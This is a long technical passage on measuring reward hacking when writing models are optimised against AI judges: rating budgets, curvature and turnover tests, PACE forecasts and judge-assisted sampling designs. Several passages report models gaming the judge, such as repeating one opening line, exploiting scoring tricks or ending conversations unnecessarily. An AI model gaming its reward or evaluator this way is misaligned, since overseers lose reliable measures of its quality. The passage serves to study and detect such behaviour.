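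The position of the peak also depends on the judge. In those experiments, larger reward models had smaller values of β, so quality bent downwards more slowly, while a larger writing model reached its peak at almost the same KL distance as a smaller one. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They varied the preference data used to train the judge from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only 40% over that range. They left a test with human preferences to future work.

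### Where to spend the ratings

If the gap only grows, it is largest at the last checkpoint, so detecting it takes the fewest ratings when they all go to essays from the two ends of the run. Rating only the ends also gives the most precise estimate of a steady trend. Spreading the same ratings equally over five evenly spaced checkpoints would double the variance of the estimated slope. Extra checkpoints make the plot look better, but most of them add little to the test.

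To detect a bend, however, the developer must also rate a middle checkpoint and compare its average with the average of the two ends. The middle counts for as much in this comparison as both ends together, so it should get half the ratings and each end a quarter. If the curve is a straight line, the difference is zero. Under the best-of-n formula, the middle is higher than the average of the ends by β*D*²/4, where *D* is the distance at the end of the run.

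In a run that ends at 1.5 times the peak distance, that difference is 0.28 rating SDs in the earlier example. Detecting it takes 397 ratings in total, with about 100 at each end and 200 in the middle. Dividing the ratings equally among the three points would take 447. Detecting the fall directly takes 2,010, even if the developer already knows where the peak is.

The curvature test is attractive because it uses only human ratings, so nobody has to convert the judge's scores. But a bend in the curve doesn't establish a turnover, because human-rated quality could level off without ever falling. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) gives the same warning about forecasting a run from ratings of the starting essays.

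To test for turnover, the developer needs ratings near the peak as well as at the end. The developer should choose the peak first and then rate fresh essays from it, because the ratings used to pick the highest of many checkpoints tend to overstate its quality. If ten checkpoints have exactly the same quality and each gets 100 ratings, the highest-rated one will on average score 0.15 rating SDs too high. Comparing it with the last checkpoint would then suggest a fall where there was none. The developer needs these fresh ratings in addition to any correction for checking the results repeatedly.

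*Autorubric* (2026) illustrates this problem using an AI judge's scores. Over ten checkpoints, the average rubric score on 81 prompts rose from 0.756 to a peak of 0.795 at step 25, and later fell. The researchers picked step 25 after seeing the curve and had no separate test set. When a second judge scored newly generated responses, the average rose only from 0.772 to 0.795. Part of the original gain may have come from picking the highest point, though the change of judge could also explain the smaller gain.

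The middle checkpoint should be halfway in *d*, which is often not halfway through the run. For a best-of-n experiment that ends at the best of 244 essays, that midpoint is the best of 7. Using the best of 25, which is halfway in KL distance, would require 46% more ratings for the curvature test, and using the n halfway between 1 and 244 would be even worse.

When Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Its square root, *d*, therefore grew steadily, and evenly spaced steps worked well. With a strong penalty, the KL distance levelled off. If a run has covered 90% of its final *d* by the halfway step, a developer who rates that step as the midpoint needs nearly eight times as many ratings to find the same bend, because the middle and final checkpoints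 are almost the same model.

Recording the KL distance at every saved checkpoint avoids this and requires no ratings. The distance may be impractical to measure for a model that revises essays from feedback without training. In that case, the judge's gain is a reasonable substitute, since it grew roughly in line with *d* in the synthetic experiments.

### Peaks in creative writing

The most relevant recent curves are in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which trained models to write stories. Its gold model was trained on votes on stories posted to Reddit and evaluated new stories every ten steps for about 460 steps.

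The step at which scores peaked varied widely between runs. With a judge of 4 billion parameters that reasoned before each verdict, the largest writing model's score peaked around step 130 and a medium-sized model's around step 320. A rule such as "rate step 300" would have caught the medium-sized model near its peak but the largest one long after. When the medium-sized model had a judge of 8 billion parameters instead, its score was highest at the final step, so a developer can't rely on the score peaking before the run ends.

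Between peak and end, the runs lost an average of 60 Elo points with judges that gave only a verdict and 130 with judges that reasoned first. On the usual scale for Elo, a rating system that turns wins and losses into scores, a story from the peak would beat one from the end 59% of the time in the first case and 68% in the second. If experts shared the gold model's preferences, about 270 direct comparisons would be enough to detect the first loss and about 60 the second. The falls in the table would take many more comparisons to detect, although some of the loss here must come from choosing the highest of 47 noisy scores as the peak.

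Experts might also see problems that the gold model's scores didn't reflect. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-scoring checkpoint had the same opening line. A rater would notice this after reading twenty of them in a shuffled pile, but not after reading only one. Before the study starts, the developer has to decide whether such repetition should count against the essays. If it should, each rater needs to see several essays from the same checkpoint.

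A commercial test on marketing emails also found an early peak. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) used two reward models to measure the gain over three rounds of AI refinement. Under the model used for refinement, the gain was 0.317 after the first round, 0.330 after the second and 0.277 after the third. Under a second model, trained on separate data, it fell from 0.355 to 0.221 and then 0.160. Rating only the original and final emails would have shown an improvement, but not that the gain under the second model was largest after one round.

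### Curves with real raters

The same rise and fall appeared earlier with human judges, so it doesn't depend on a synthetic gold model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several models against the same reward model, each with a different penalty for moving away from the starting model, and paid people to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences.

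Stiennon and colleagues had to optimise very far to show this fall so clearly. One of their overoptimised models was at a KL distance of 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the models they finally used, which put it about four times as far from the start in terms of *d*. A developer who stops at a sensible point will rarely have such an obvious fall to measure. The study also found that best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar human-rated quality when the reward model's average score was the same, which supports using the judge's gain to compare methods.

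Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, saw the same pattern when crowdworkers compared answers to everyday instructions. Win rates against a fixed reference model rose and then fell as optimisation increased. They did not fall when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training preferences and the evaluation, which is a reason to be cautious about replacing people with a strong AI judge.

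Their figures also show that even a respectable human study can reliably detect only fairly large differences. Crowdworkers judged each model on 805 instructions, at a cost of $242 per model, and the standard errors were about 1.7 percentage points. If the results for two models are independent, such a study has 80% power to detect a difference of about 6.7 points. The starting model won 44.3% of its comparisons, the best of 16 answers won 51%, and the best of 1,024 won 50.7%. People rated the best of 16 and the best of 1,024 almost the same, although the best of 1,024 is 1.8 times as far from the starting model. The study was barely large enough to detect the whole gain from best-of-n selection, and too small to reliably detect a slight fall between the best of 16 and the best of 1,024.

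The general shape holds with real people, but the exact formulas remain untested on them at the distances where quality starts to fall. Choi and colleagues predicted gains from human ratings, but only up to a KL distance of 0.10. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have had experts rate a series of essay checkpoints from before the quality peak to after it. Most of the newer evidence from people comes from companies measuring what users do in their products.

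*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot for social conversation. Before launch, people preferred each new version to the last in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward model predicted 53.6% to 57.6%. Here too, the gap between predicted and actual win rates is easier to establish than the change in human preference. Detecting a four-point gap would take about 1,230 human comparisons, while showing that a true win rate of 51.5% is above 50% would take about 8,700.

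The developers optimized version 12 harder against the reward model. It scored higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from users, but a measure of active users' engagement with the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The developers now try to keep the reward model's win rate below 65%. These results suggest a turnover but don't establish one, because each version started from a different predecessor and engagement isn't the same as quality.

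In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the human signal did not turn down. The developers trained a chatbot to attract "love" reactions and tested two strengths of optimisation on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version. The reaction rate rose by 9.7% with moderate optimisation and by 28% with stronger optimisation, in line with the reward model's predictions. But the stronger version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Because users did leave more reactions, neither a gap test nor a turnover test based on those reactions would have caught the problem.

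## Forecasting the human gain before training: the PACE study

A developer can also collect expert ratings before optimisation and use them to estimate how much human-rated quality will rise. Choi and colleagues' method for this, PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), requires a fixed judge and a pool of texts people have already rated, such as essays from the starting model. In their example, a developer has 300 rated texts and must decide whether to generate 1,000 more and optimise them against a reward model.

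### Reweighting a pool of texts

Choi and colleagues model gentle optimisation as a change in how often each text in the pool appears. At the start, every text is equally likely. Optimisation multiplies each text's probability by exp(*t* × judge score), where *t* is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. No other reweighting reaches the same average judge score with a smaller KL distance from the start. The human gain is the weighted average of the human scores minus their ordinary average, and for small distances it follows

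gain ≈ A√d + Bd

Here *d* is the KL distance itself, but in the previous section it was the square root of that distance. The formula therefore has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. The coefficients don't have to match, because Gao and colleagues fitted theirs to results over long distances, while A and B describe the curve near the start.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a simple reason for the square root. A small change to a model shifts its average score in proportion to the size of the change, but the KL distance grows with the square of that size, so the score shifts in proportion to the square root of the KL distance. The reward model's score rose roughly this way in the study's training runs.

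To calculate the coefficients, let *Z* be a text's judge score after rescaling to a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and let *H* be its human score minus the average human score. Then

A = √2 × average of (H × Z)

B = average of (H × Z²) − ⅔ × average of (H × Z) × average of Z³

A measures alignment between the judge and humans. It equals √2 times the correlation between their scores times the SD of the human scores. A√*d* is therefore the correlation times √(2*d*) SDs, which is the ceiling from Aouad and colleagues.

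B measures how the gain curves. Its first part is negative when texts with extreme judge scores, whether high or low, tend to have below-average human scores. The second part corrects for skewed judge scores. If a few texts score far above the rest, shifting weight towards them uses up more KL distance.

Near the start, A√*d* is also roughly the human gain that the regression conversion predicts. So when the judge's scores are symmetric, the gap left after regression is about −B*d*.

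### A pool of five essays

| Essay | Judge score | Human score | H × Z | H × Z² | Share of the pool at *d* = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.83 | −4.0 | 9% |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 13% |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 18% |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 35% |

The average of H × Z is 0.71, so A is 1. The average of H × Z² is −0.7. The correction is zero because the judge's scores are symmetric, so B is also −0.7. At a KL distance of 0.10, the forecast from alignment alone is a gain of 0.32 points. Including B lowers the forecast to 0.25. The exact gain, calculated from the shares in the last column, is 0.24.

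In this pool, stronger optimisation eventually lowers quality, because the essay the judge scores highest is only average. But B can also be negative when optimisation never lowers quality. Suppose the humans still give the first essay 4 but give the other four 6.5. A is again 1 and B is −0.5, yet no amount of optimisation can lower quality, because it only removes the one bad essay. The gain levels off at 0.5, while the formula, if extended that far, would predict a peak at *d* = 1 and then a fall. Choi and colleagues therefore treat a negative B as a sign of saturation and don't predict collapse.

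### Tests on summaries, translations and stories

The researchers tested PACE on texts that several people had already rated. They picked 30% of the texts at random, calculated A and B from those, and forecast the gain from reweighting the other 70%. They then compared the forecast with the exact gain and repeated the process with 50 random splits.

SummEval is a collection of 1,600 news summaries rated by experts and crowdworkers. The translations come from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, and the stories come from OpenMEVA, a test set for story-scoring methods. In most of the tests, one of the human raters served as the "judge", and the average of the other raters was the human score. Only one main test used an AI judge, GPT-4o, which scored the SummEval summaries.

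The table gives the average errors at a KL distance of 0.10. Each dataset has its own scale, so only errors in the same row are comparable.

| Texts and judge | Actual gain | Error with A and B | Error with A alone | Error with reliability alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SummEval, human judge | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| SummEval, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| WMT, human judge | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
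| OpenMEVA, human judge | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

In every row, PACE's error was far smaller than the actual gain, which is the error that a forecast of no gain would have. The last column is based on the assumption that the judge's score is human quality plus random noise. For GPT-4o, this assumption gave a worse forecast than predicting no gain. Reliable raters make quality easier to measure, but a developer can't infer from their reliability whether the judge agrees with them.

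Having the ratings seems to matter more than the exact formula. A standard method that fits a curve to the same calibration texts was about as accurate as PACE, although its curve can never decrease and so would miss any downturn.

None of these texts are essays. The closest are the stories in *OpenMEVA* (2021), which include five-sentence stories of about 50 words and longer ones cut to about 250. For these stories, adding B reduced the average error over several distances by only 6%, and the confidence interval for the improvement included zero. When Choi and colleagues applied coefficients from SummEval to the stories, the error was more than seven times as large as with coefficients from the stories themselves. A developer working on essays would probably need to rate some essays.

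Forecasting for new essay prompts could also be harder than in these tests, because the random splits held out texts but not their sources. Summaries of the same article could therefore appear in both the calibration and test sets.

### Why B needs more ratings than A

Depending on the dataset, 25% to 53% of the 95% confidence intervals for B included zero. The typical errors in A and B were about the same size (roughly 0.04 each with GPT-4o as the judge), but B is harder to distinguish from zero because it is usually smaller. With three reward models as judges on SummEval, A ranged from 0.14 to 0.28, while B ranged from −0.20 to 0.01.

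If the judge's scores follow a bell curve and correlate weakly with the ratings, both coefficients have a standard error of about √2 × rating SD / √*n*, where *n* is the number of texts, each rated once. With a rating SD of 1 and 80% power, it takes about 250 ratings to detect an A of 0.25 and about 1,570 to detect a B of −0.1.

B also depends heavily on a few texts, because squaring *Z* gives extra weight to extreme judge scores. If scores follow a bell curve, fewer than 5% of texts lie more than two SDs from the average, but they account for about a quarter of the total of *Z*². Errors in the judge's scores can distort B even more. When the researchers gave 1% of the OpenMEVA stories judge scores that were wrong by 8 SDs, the resulting estimates of B correlated at −0.11 with the original ones.

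These errors matter little close to the start. At a KL distance of 0.10, an error of 0.04 in B shifts the forecast by only 0.004, compared with 0.013 for the same error in A. Beyond a distance of 1, an error in B shifts the forecast more than an equal error in A.

A second expert rating per summary reduced the average error in B from 0.0618 to 0.0428, or by 31%. Averaging alone can't explain all of this, since averaging two equally noisy ratings cuts random error by at most 29%. The same two experts also supplied the human scores for the held-out summaries, so adding the second one made the forecast better reflect the particular people whose scores it had to predict. Going from one crowdworker to four reduced the error by only 10%.

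These results also don't show that a second rating is better than another text, because the number of texts stayed the same. A and B are averages over texts, so the earlier argument for rating more essays once each should apply. With GPT-4o as the judge, each calibration set had 480 summaries with eight ratings each, and the standard error of B was about 0.038. By the approximation above, about 1,400 summaries with one rating each would have given the same precision with well under half of the 3,840 ratings.

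Choi and colleagues haven't validated the method with single ratings. They needed repeated ratings when one person served as the judge and the others supplied the human score. With an AI judge, random noise in single ratings makes A and B less precise but doesn't bias them, so one rating per essay should work in principle.

Noisier ratings can cancel out the benefit of including B. When the researchers added random noise to the calibration ratings, B no longer improved the forecast if the noise equaled one rating SD for experts or half a rating SD for crowdworkers. They then clipped ratings that fell outside the scale to its nearest endpoint. Before clipping, noise of one SD halves a rating's reliability, and noise of half an SD lowers it by a fifth. Clipping pulls down the highest ratings and may have made the noise more harmful than usual.

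The PACE study recommends reporting forecasts with and without B when B's confidence interval includes zero. Whether a forecast includes B can affect real decisions. One test assumed that a developer would proceed only if the lower end of the predicted gain exceeded 0.1 SD in human scores. With GPT-4o, including B changed the decision in about a quarter of the splits.

### From reweighting to training

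The main tests stop at a KL distance of 0.10, though an extra check on SummEval went to 0.20. Choosing the better of two samples gives a distance of about 0.19. Choi and colleagues calculated 2,101 best-of-n cases and found only four within 0.10. In all four, at least 85% of the texts tied for the judge's top score, so choosing between two texts often made no difference. In the previous section's example, human quality peaked at a distance of 2, which is 20 times the main tests' limit.

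Their one test with training used a small language model and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers used one reward model to choose the pairs and a second in place of human raters. They calculated A and B from answers to 99 prompts and forecast the gain on 200 others. They looked at ten checkpoints with an average KL distance of 0.10 or less.

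The trained model gained 0.021 on average, compared with a forecast of about 0.038. Ideal reweighting would have gained 0.042 at the same distances, so training achieved only about half of the available gain. In this test, forecasting no gain would have been only slightly less accurate than PACE.

Even these gains were measured on existing answers. The researchers kept 32 answers per prompt from the starting model and used the trained model's probabilities to reweight them, so the test couldn't detect a change in quality caused by answers outside that pool.

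A developer who used the forecast as a baseline could mistake such a shortfall for reward hacking, because training can increase KL distance through changes that affect neither the judge's score nor human-rated quality. The gap test avoids this problem because it starts from the judge's actual gain.

### What early ratings can save

A gap test already requires expert ratings of the starting essays, so the developer can get A and B from those ratings at no extra cost. If A is close to zero, the judge is a poor target for optimisation, and the developer can improve the judge before paying for a training run.

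In the invented run from the first section, the judge's gain of one SD requires a KL distance of at least 0.5 if its scores follow a bell curve. A is about 0.71, so A alone predicts the same 0.5-point gain as the regression. The experts' gain of 0.4 would mean a B of −0.2.

Detecting a B of −0.2 with 80% power would take roughly 330 single ratings of starting essays, compared with 1,570 ratings at each of two checkpoints to detect the 0.1-point gap after training. This potential reduction depends on using the formula at five times the distance covered by the main tests. The method also works only for errors already visible in the starting model's essays.

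Earlier calculations favoured a different prompt for every essay because this makes averages more precise. But if the judge and the experts both prefer essays on interesting prompts, that shared preference raises A even though training can't choose the prompts. Rating at least two essays per prompt lets the developer calculate A and B within prompts, as Choi and colleagues did in the training test.

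Researchers can also use the forecast to identify checkpoints that aren't worth rating. With GPT-4o as the judge, the human gain at a distance of 0.10 was 0.068 points. If the rating SD is 1 point, confirming a gain that small would take about 3,400 texts per checkpoint, so it makes more sense to save most of the expert ratings for later in the run.

Those later ratings remain essential because a judge may overrate texts that the starting model rarely writes. Suppose one essay in 1,000 uses a trick that earns it the judge's highest score. A sample of 300 essays from the starting model would miss the trick 74% of the time, but the judge's top choice out of 1,000 would use it 63% of the time. A and B could look excellent even though optimisation would favour the trick.

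In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose collecting some human ratings of the kinds of outputs that optimisation is likely to produce. Their method, envelope sampling, draws outputs from a model already optimised against the current judge, giving extra weight to the less likely ones. Experts rate this sample, and the developer uses the ratings to correct the judge before the final optimisation. In tests on clinical notes and on flattering answers, this reduced reward hacking, whereas correcting the judge with ratings of the starting model's outputs did not.

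The method assumes that the judge is already fairly close to human opinion, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say developers usually can't verify. It also requires some trial optimisation. A developer who can run a trial could use some of the early ratings on essays from it, but should keep those ratings separate when calculating A and B, because the trial essays aren't a random sample of the starting model's work.

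## Using judge scores to save human ratings: the two-stage sampling design

So far, the gap test has used little more than the judge's average score. But the judge scores every essay, and those individual scores can reduce the number of essays that experts have to read. If an expert sample happens to contain better essays than usual for its checkpoint, the experts' mean rating will be too high. The judge's scores will probably show that the sample is strong, so the developer can adjust for it.

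Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, builds a study design on this idea, mainly for medical uses of AI. In the first stage, the judge scores every essay. In the second, experts rate a random subset. In its simplest form, the estimate of human quality is

estimated human mean = judge's mean over all essays + mean of (expert rating − judge score) over the rated essays

The table shows five invented essays and the ratings that experts would give if they read them all.

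| Essay | Judge score | Expert rating | Expert − judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Mean | 7.0 | 5.4 | −1.6 |

The developer can afford only two ratings. If the random draw picks essays 2 and 5, the experts' mean is 6.0. The judge overrated those two essays by 1.5 points on average, and subtracting 1.5 from its mean of 7.0 for all five essays gives 5.5, much closer to the true mean of 5.4. Across the ten possible pairs, the corrected estimate lies between 5.0 and 6.0, while the plain mean of two ratings ranges from 4.0 to 7.0. Both methods average 5.4 across these pairs, so the judge's overrating doesn't bias the corrected estimate. The correction is precise because the judge overrates all five essays by similar amounts.

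### How many ratings the judge replaces

The saving depends on R², the share of the variance in expert ratings that the judge's scores predict. For a straight-line relation, R² is the square of the correlation between the two. If the judge scores *N* essays and experts rate *n* of them, Kim's formula is

variance of the estimated mean = (rating variance / N) × [1 + (N/n − 1) × (1 − R²)]

If experts rated every essay, N/n − 1 would be zero and only rating variance / N would remain. The rest is the price of leaving some essays to the judge. Let *n\** be the number of ratings that a study without a judge would need. Setting the variance equal to rating variance / *n\** and solving for *n* gives

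n = n\* × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n\*/N)

As the judge scores more essays, the denominator approaches 1 and the number of ratings falls towards a floor of *n\**(1 − R²). In Kim's example, *n\** is 200 and R² is 0.7. With 2,000 judge scores, 65 expert ratings are enough, close to the floor of 60. A developer who can afford 100 ratings needs only 400 judge scores. (The formula gives 93 ratings at that point, so there is a little to spare.)

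The next table applies the formula to the 393 ratings per checkpoint that detect a gap of 0.2 rating SDs.

| R² | Ratings per checkpoint, 2,000 judge scores | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 361 | 354 |
| 0.2 | 328 | 315 |
| 0.4 | 256 | 236 |
| 0.7 | 137 | 118 |

If writing and judging an essay costs five cents and an expert rating costs $4.17, the two-stage design with R² = 0.4 costs about $1,170 per checkpoint, compared with $1,660 for expert ratings alone. Generating 10,000 essays instead of 2,000 would save another 16 ratings, or $67, but the extra essays would cost $400.

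The plateau and decline tests need those extra essays because they concern only human quality. The gap test can reach the floor without them if the developer uses the regression conversion. The gap is then the change in the average difference between the converted judge score and the expert rating, which the developer can calculate from the rated essays.

These figures assume the regression slope is known. When the error in estimating the slope is included, the invented run, where R² is 0.25, requires roughly 540 essays per checkpoint. Comparing judge and expert scores essay by essay reduces that to about 442.

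### Prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians have long used this kind of correction, which they call model-assisted estimation. *More power to you* (Mozer and Miratrix, 2023) applied it to education trials that compared essays by pupils who took part in a teaching programme with essays by pupils who didn't. If R² is 0.5 and experts have rated a quarter of the essays, the correction cuts the variance by 37.5%. Kim's formula gives the same figure, but Kim solves it for the number of ratings so that a developer can use it to plan a study.

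In machine learning, the method is known as prediction-powered inference, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). With a poor predictor, it can require more human labels than using human labels alone. When the paper's deforestation analysis was repeated with a cruder prediction model, the method needed 40 human labels to reach a significant result, compared with 35 when using only human labels.

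A weight on the judge's scores solves most of this problem. The version in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) is equivalent to

estimated human mean = w × judge's mean + mean of (expert rating − w × judge score)

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and a weight of 1 gives the simple correction from the five essays. The estimate is unbiased for any weight the developer fixes in advance, no matter how biased the judge is. Suppose the judge's scores and the expert ratings have equal SDs and a correlation of 0.5. A weight of 1 then doesn't reduce the variance, while a weight of 0.5 cuts it by a quarter. The best weight, given plenty of judge scores, is the slope of the regression of expert ratings on judge scores. Kim's formula assumes the developer uses this weight.

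The developer has to estimate that slope, and with very few ratings the estimate can be bad enough to cancel the benefit. In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) used PPI++, the standard method with an estimated weight, to estimate how often language models refuse requests. For one model, the error was about 30% lower than with human labels alone, but for another it was up to 20% higher. Extra judge scores don't prevent this, because PPI++ relies on the small labelled sample even with infinitely many predictions (*No Free Lunch*, 2025).

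Eyre and Madras suspect that the failures come from predictions that hardly vary, because the slope has their variance in its denominator. A judge that gives nearly every essay full marks late in a training run would cause the same problem. They recommend ridge regression, which adds a constant to that denominator and so pulls the weight towards zero. In the case where PPI++ did worse than human labels alone, ridge regression did about 10% better than the labels alone.

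The danger is small for studies of the size considered here. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and the number of judge scores is unlimited, estimating the weight helps on average whenever R² exceeds 1/(*n* − 2). This threshold is 0.08 with 15 ratings and 0.005 with 200.

### Agreement doesn't replace the correction

Researchers often check an AI judge against a few human ratings, report good agreement, and then run significance tests on the judge's scores alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated this practice and found that it produces many false positives. For scores on a five-point scale, the false positive rate was highest when quadratic weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". The rate returned to the intended 5% only when kappa was above 0.99. This is probably because a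 judge with little random error produces small standard errors, so even a slight bias towards one group looks significant.

Arawjo gives an example with 860 essays that English learners wrote on four topics. Trained raters gave the topics nearly equal average scores, from 3.06 to 3.15 on a five-point scale. A panel of six AI judges overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06. Although the panel agreed fairly well with the raters (weighted kappa = 0.66), a test on its scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). After correction with 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of essays for the correction, the corrected test gave a false positive 5% of the time.

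The same problem can arise with checkpoints instead of topics. If training teaches the model to write essays that the judge overrates, a test on raw judge scores will show a significant improvement, and adding more essays will make it more significant. In a benchmark by Landesberg and Narayan, the 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions.

Arawjo's package for these corrections, evalstats, also estimates how many human ratings the judge saves. In the essay example, 30 ratings per topic worked as well as 47 would have without the judge. In the simulations, an R² of 0.4 multiplied the effective number of ratings by about 1.5. Arawjo considers a judge with an R² below 0.2 not worth using, but that threshold seems too strict for a training run, where the developer has already paid for the judge. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 ratings per group,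 and evalstats does not report corrected results with fewer than 15.

### How large R² can be

With unlimited judge scores, the multiplier is 1/(1 − R²), so doubling the effective number of ratings requires an R² of 0.5, or a correlation of about 0.71. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that no unbiased method can more than double the effective number of ratings when answers are simply right or wrong, people label a uniform random sample, and the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

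A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge misjudges 10. At best, the judge flags all ten wrong answers along with ten right ones, which gives an R² of 0.44 and a multiplier of 1.8. Agreement is also a poor guide to the saving. If the model is right 95% of the time and the judge approves 95% of answers at random, the judge's verdicts agree with the truth about 90% of the time, but R² is zero.

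In tests that compared GPT-4's judgments of chatbot answers with experts' judgments, the multiplier came close to two for some models but never reached it. On a multiple-choice exam, it exceeded two only when the judge was stronger than the model being evaluated. Dorner and colleagues also allow for exceptions when judging is much easier than doing the task.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to essay ratings, which aren't right or wrong, but noise in the ratings also limits how many a judge can save. No judge can predict an individual expert's mood or fatigue, so R² against single ratings can't exceed their reliability. At a reliability of 0.5, even a judge that measured human quality perfectly would at most halve the number of ratings needed. A judge whose scores correlated at 0.8 with human quality would have an R² of 0.32 at that reliability, or 0.48 at the reliability of 0.75 from the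 AP Chinese stories.

Real judges vary widely in how well their scores predict human ratings. The patent judge in the study by Koike-Akino and colleagues had an R² of 0.52 with an attorney's scores. For the best judge of spoken conversations in the study by Züfle and colleagues, the rank correlation suggests an R² of only about 0.1.

A correlation across many prompts can also overstate the saving. Landesberg (2026) analysed four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The judge's correlation with the reference labels was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, so R² drops from 0.22 to 0.07. Much of the overall agreement came from some prompts getting better responses than others. When both checkpoints write on the same prompts, those differences already cancel out, so the developer should use the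 lower figure. In the earlier paired-prompt example, an R² of 0.07 would reduce the requirement only from 295 essays per checkpoint to about 273. The experts also have to rate both essays on every sampled prompt, because the correction for paired data requires complete pairs.

### When exploitation weakens the judge

A model that exploits the judge may also make the judge's scores less informative. Some essays from late in training will score high because they are good and others because they use a trick, so R² will fall. Judge scores will then save fewer ratings when the developer most wants the saving. With unlimited judge scores, the number of ratings required falls from 393 to 236 at an R² of 0.4, but only to 354 at 0.1.

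*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) provides some direct evidence of this loss. It trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulated environments. The correlation between the flawed reward and the true one was lower for trained agents than for early ones, but it was usually still high, even though the trained agents were hacking the reward. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a high R² at a late checkpoint as evidence that the run is free of reward hacking. Correlation measures whether the judge ranks essays from one checkpoint correctly, and the judge could do that while overrating all of them by a point.

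Heavier optimisation can make the correlation negative, as Stiennon and colleagues found. Within a checkpoint, a negative correlation would still save ratings, because the saving depends on R², which is positive whatever the sign of the correlation. The best weight would then be negative, but some software restricts the weight to between 0 and 1 and would discard this information.

If R² is 0.4 at the start of the run and 0.1 at the end, detecting a gap of 0.2 with 80% power takes 295 ratings per checkpoint. A developer who budgeted for 236 after a pilot on the starting essays would have only 71% power. Kim warns that overestimating R² in a pilot leaves a study with too few ratings, and suggests planning with a low value. Ratings of another model's texts are also an unreliable guide. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that reward models that were accurate on other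 models' outputs, but not on those of the model in training, tended to cause reward hacking. The developer could instead re-estimate R² from the first batch of ratings of late essays and add more if necessary, following rules set in advance for analyzing the data more than once.

The study needs more ratings only when the variance in expert ratings that the judge's scores don't explain grows, and R² can fall without that happening. Restriction of range lowers R², just as it lowers reliability. Suppose optimisation bunches the judge's scores near the top of the scale and halves their SD, while their relation with expert ratings stays the same. R² then falls from 0.4 to 0.14, but detecting a gap of a given number of points takes as many ratings as before. The developer should therefore track the unexplained variance as well as R².

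The correction can use scores from a different judge than the one the model is optimizing for. In the essay-editing study, a second judge with no conversation history stayed closer to the human scores, and its R² might fall less. Mozer and Miratrix predicted ratings from over 300 measures of each text, such as length and vocabulary. They split the essays into five parts and predicted the ratings in each part with a model fitted to the other four, so that no essay's own rating influenced its prediction. A second judge may also make systematic errors, but new expert ratings correct for them unless the experts make the same errors.

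### Fresh ratings at every checkpoint

Detecting exploitation requires re-estimating the correction during the run. Estimating it only once, on the starting model's essays, would take fewer expert ratings but would hide the gap. Once the judge's scores are on the experts' scale, the gap is the amount by which the correction has changed since the start, so reusing the old correction sets it to zero. In the invented run, this would turn the judge's rise into an estimated human gain of 0.5 points, even if experts thought the late essays were terrible.

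The estimate stays unbiased only if experts rate a new random sample at each checkpoint. Dorner and colleagues make the same point about comparing models. A judge's bias can differ greatly from one model to the next, so the evaluator has to collect labels even to learn that the bias is zero.

Landesberg and Narayan allow the starting correction to be reused if a small sample of fresh ratings passes their test of the mean residual. That is reasonable for comparing ordinary models, but in a search for reward hacking, the residual test is the same as the gap test, so it needs as many ratings. With 50 fresh ratings and an R² of 0.4, it would miss a gap of 0.2 rating SDs more than half the time, even if the starting correction were known exactly.

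The developer also has to avoid tuning the judge on these ratings. If they adjust the judge's prompt to fix its disagreements with the experts, the judge will fit the rated essays better than the unrated ones, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo recommends tuning the judge on an entirely separate set.

More judge scores can't compensate for too few experts, because they don't reduce the error from experts' differing tastes in style. As judge scores reduce the other errors, this one becomes a larger share of the total.

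### Whether to target the highest-scoring essays

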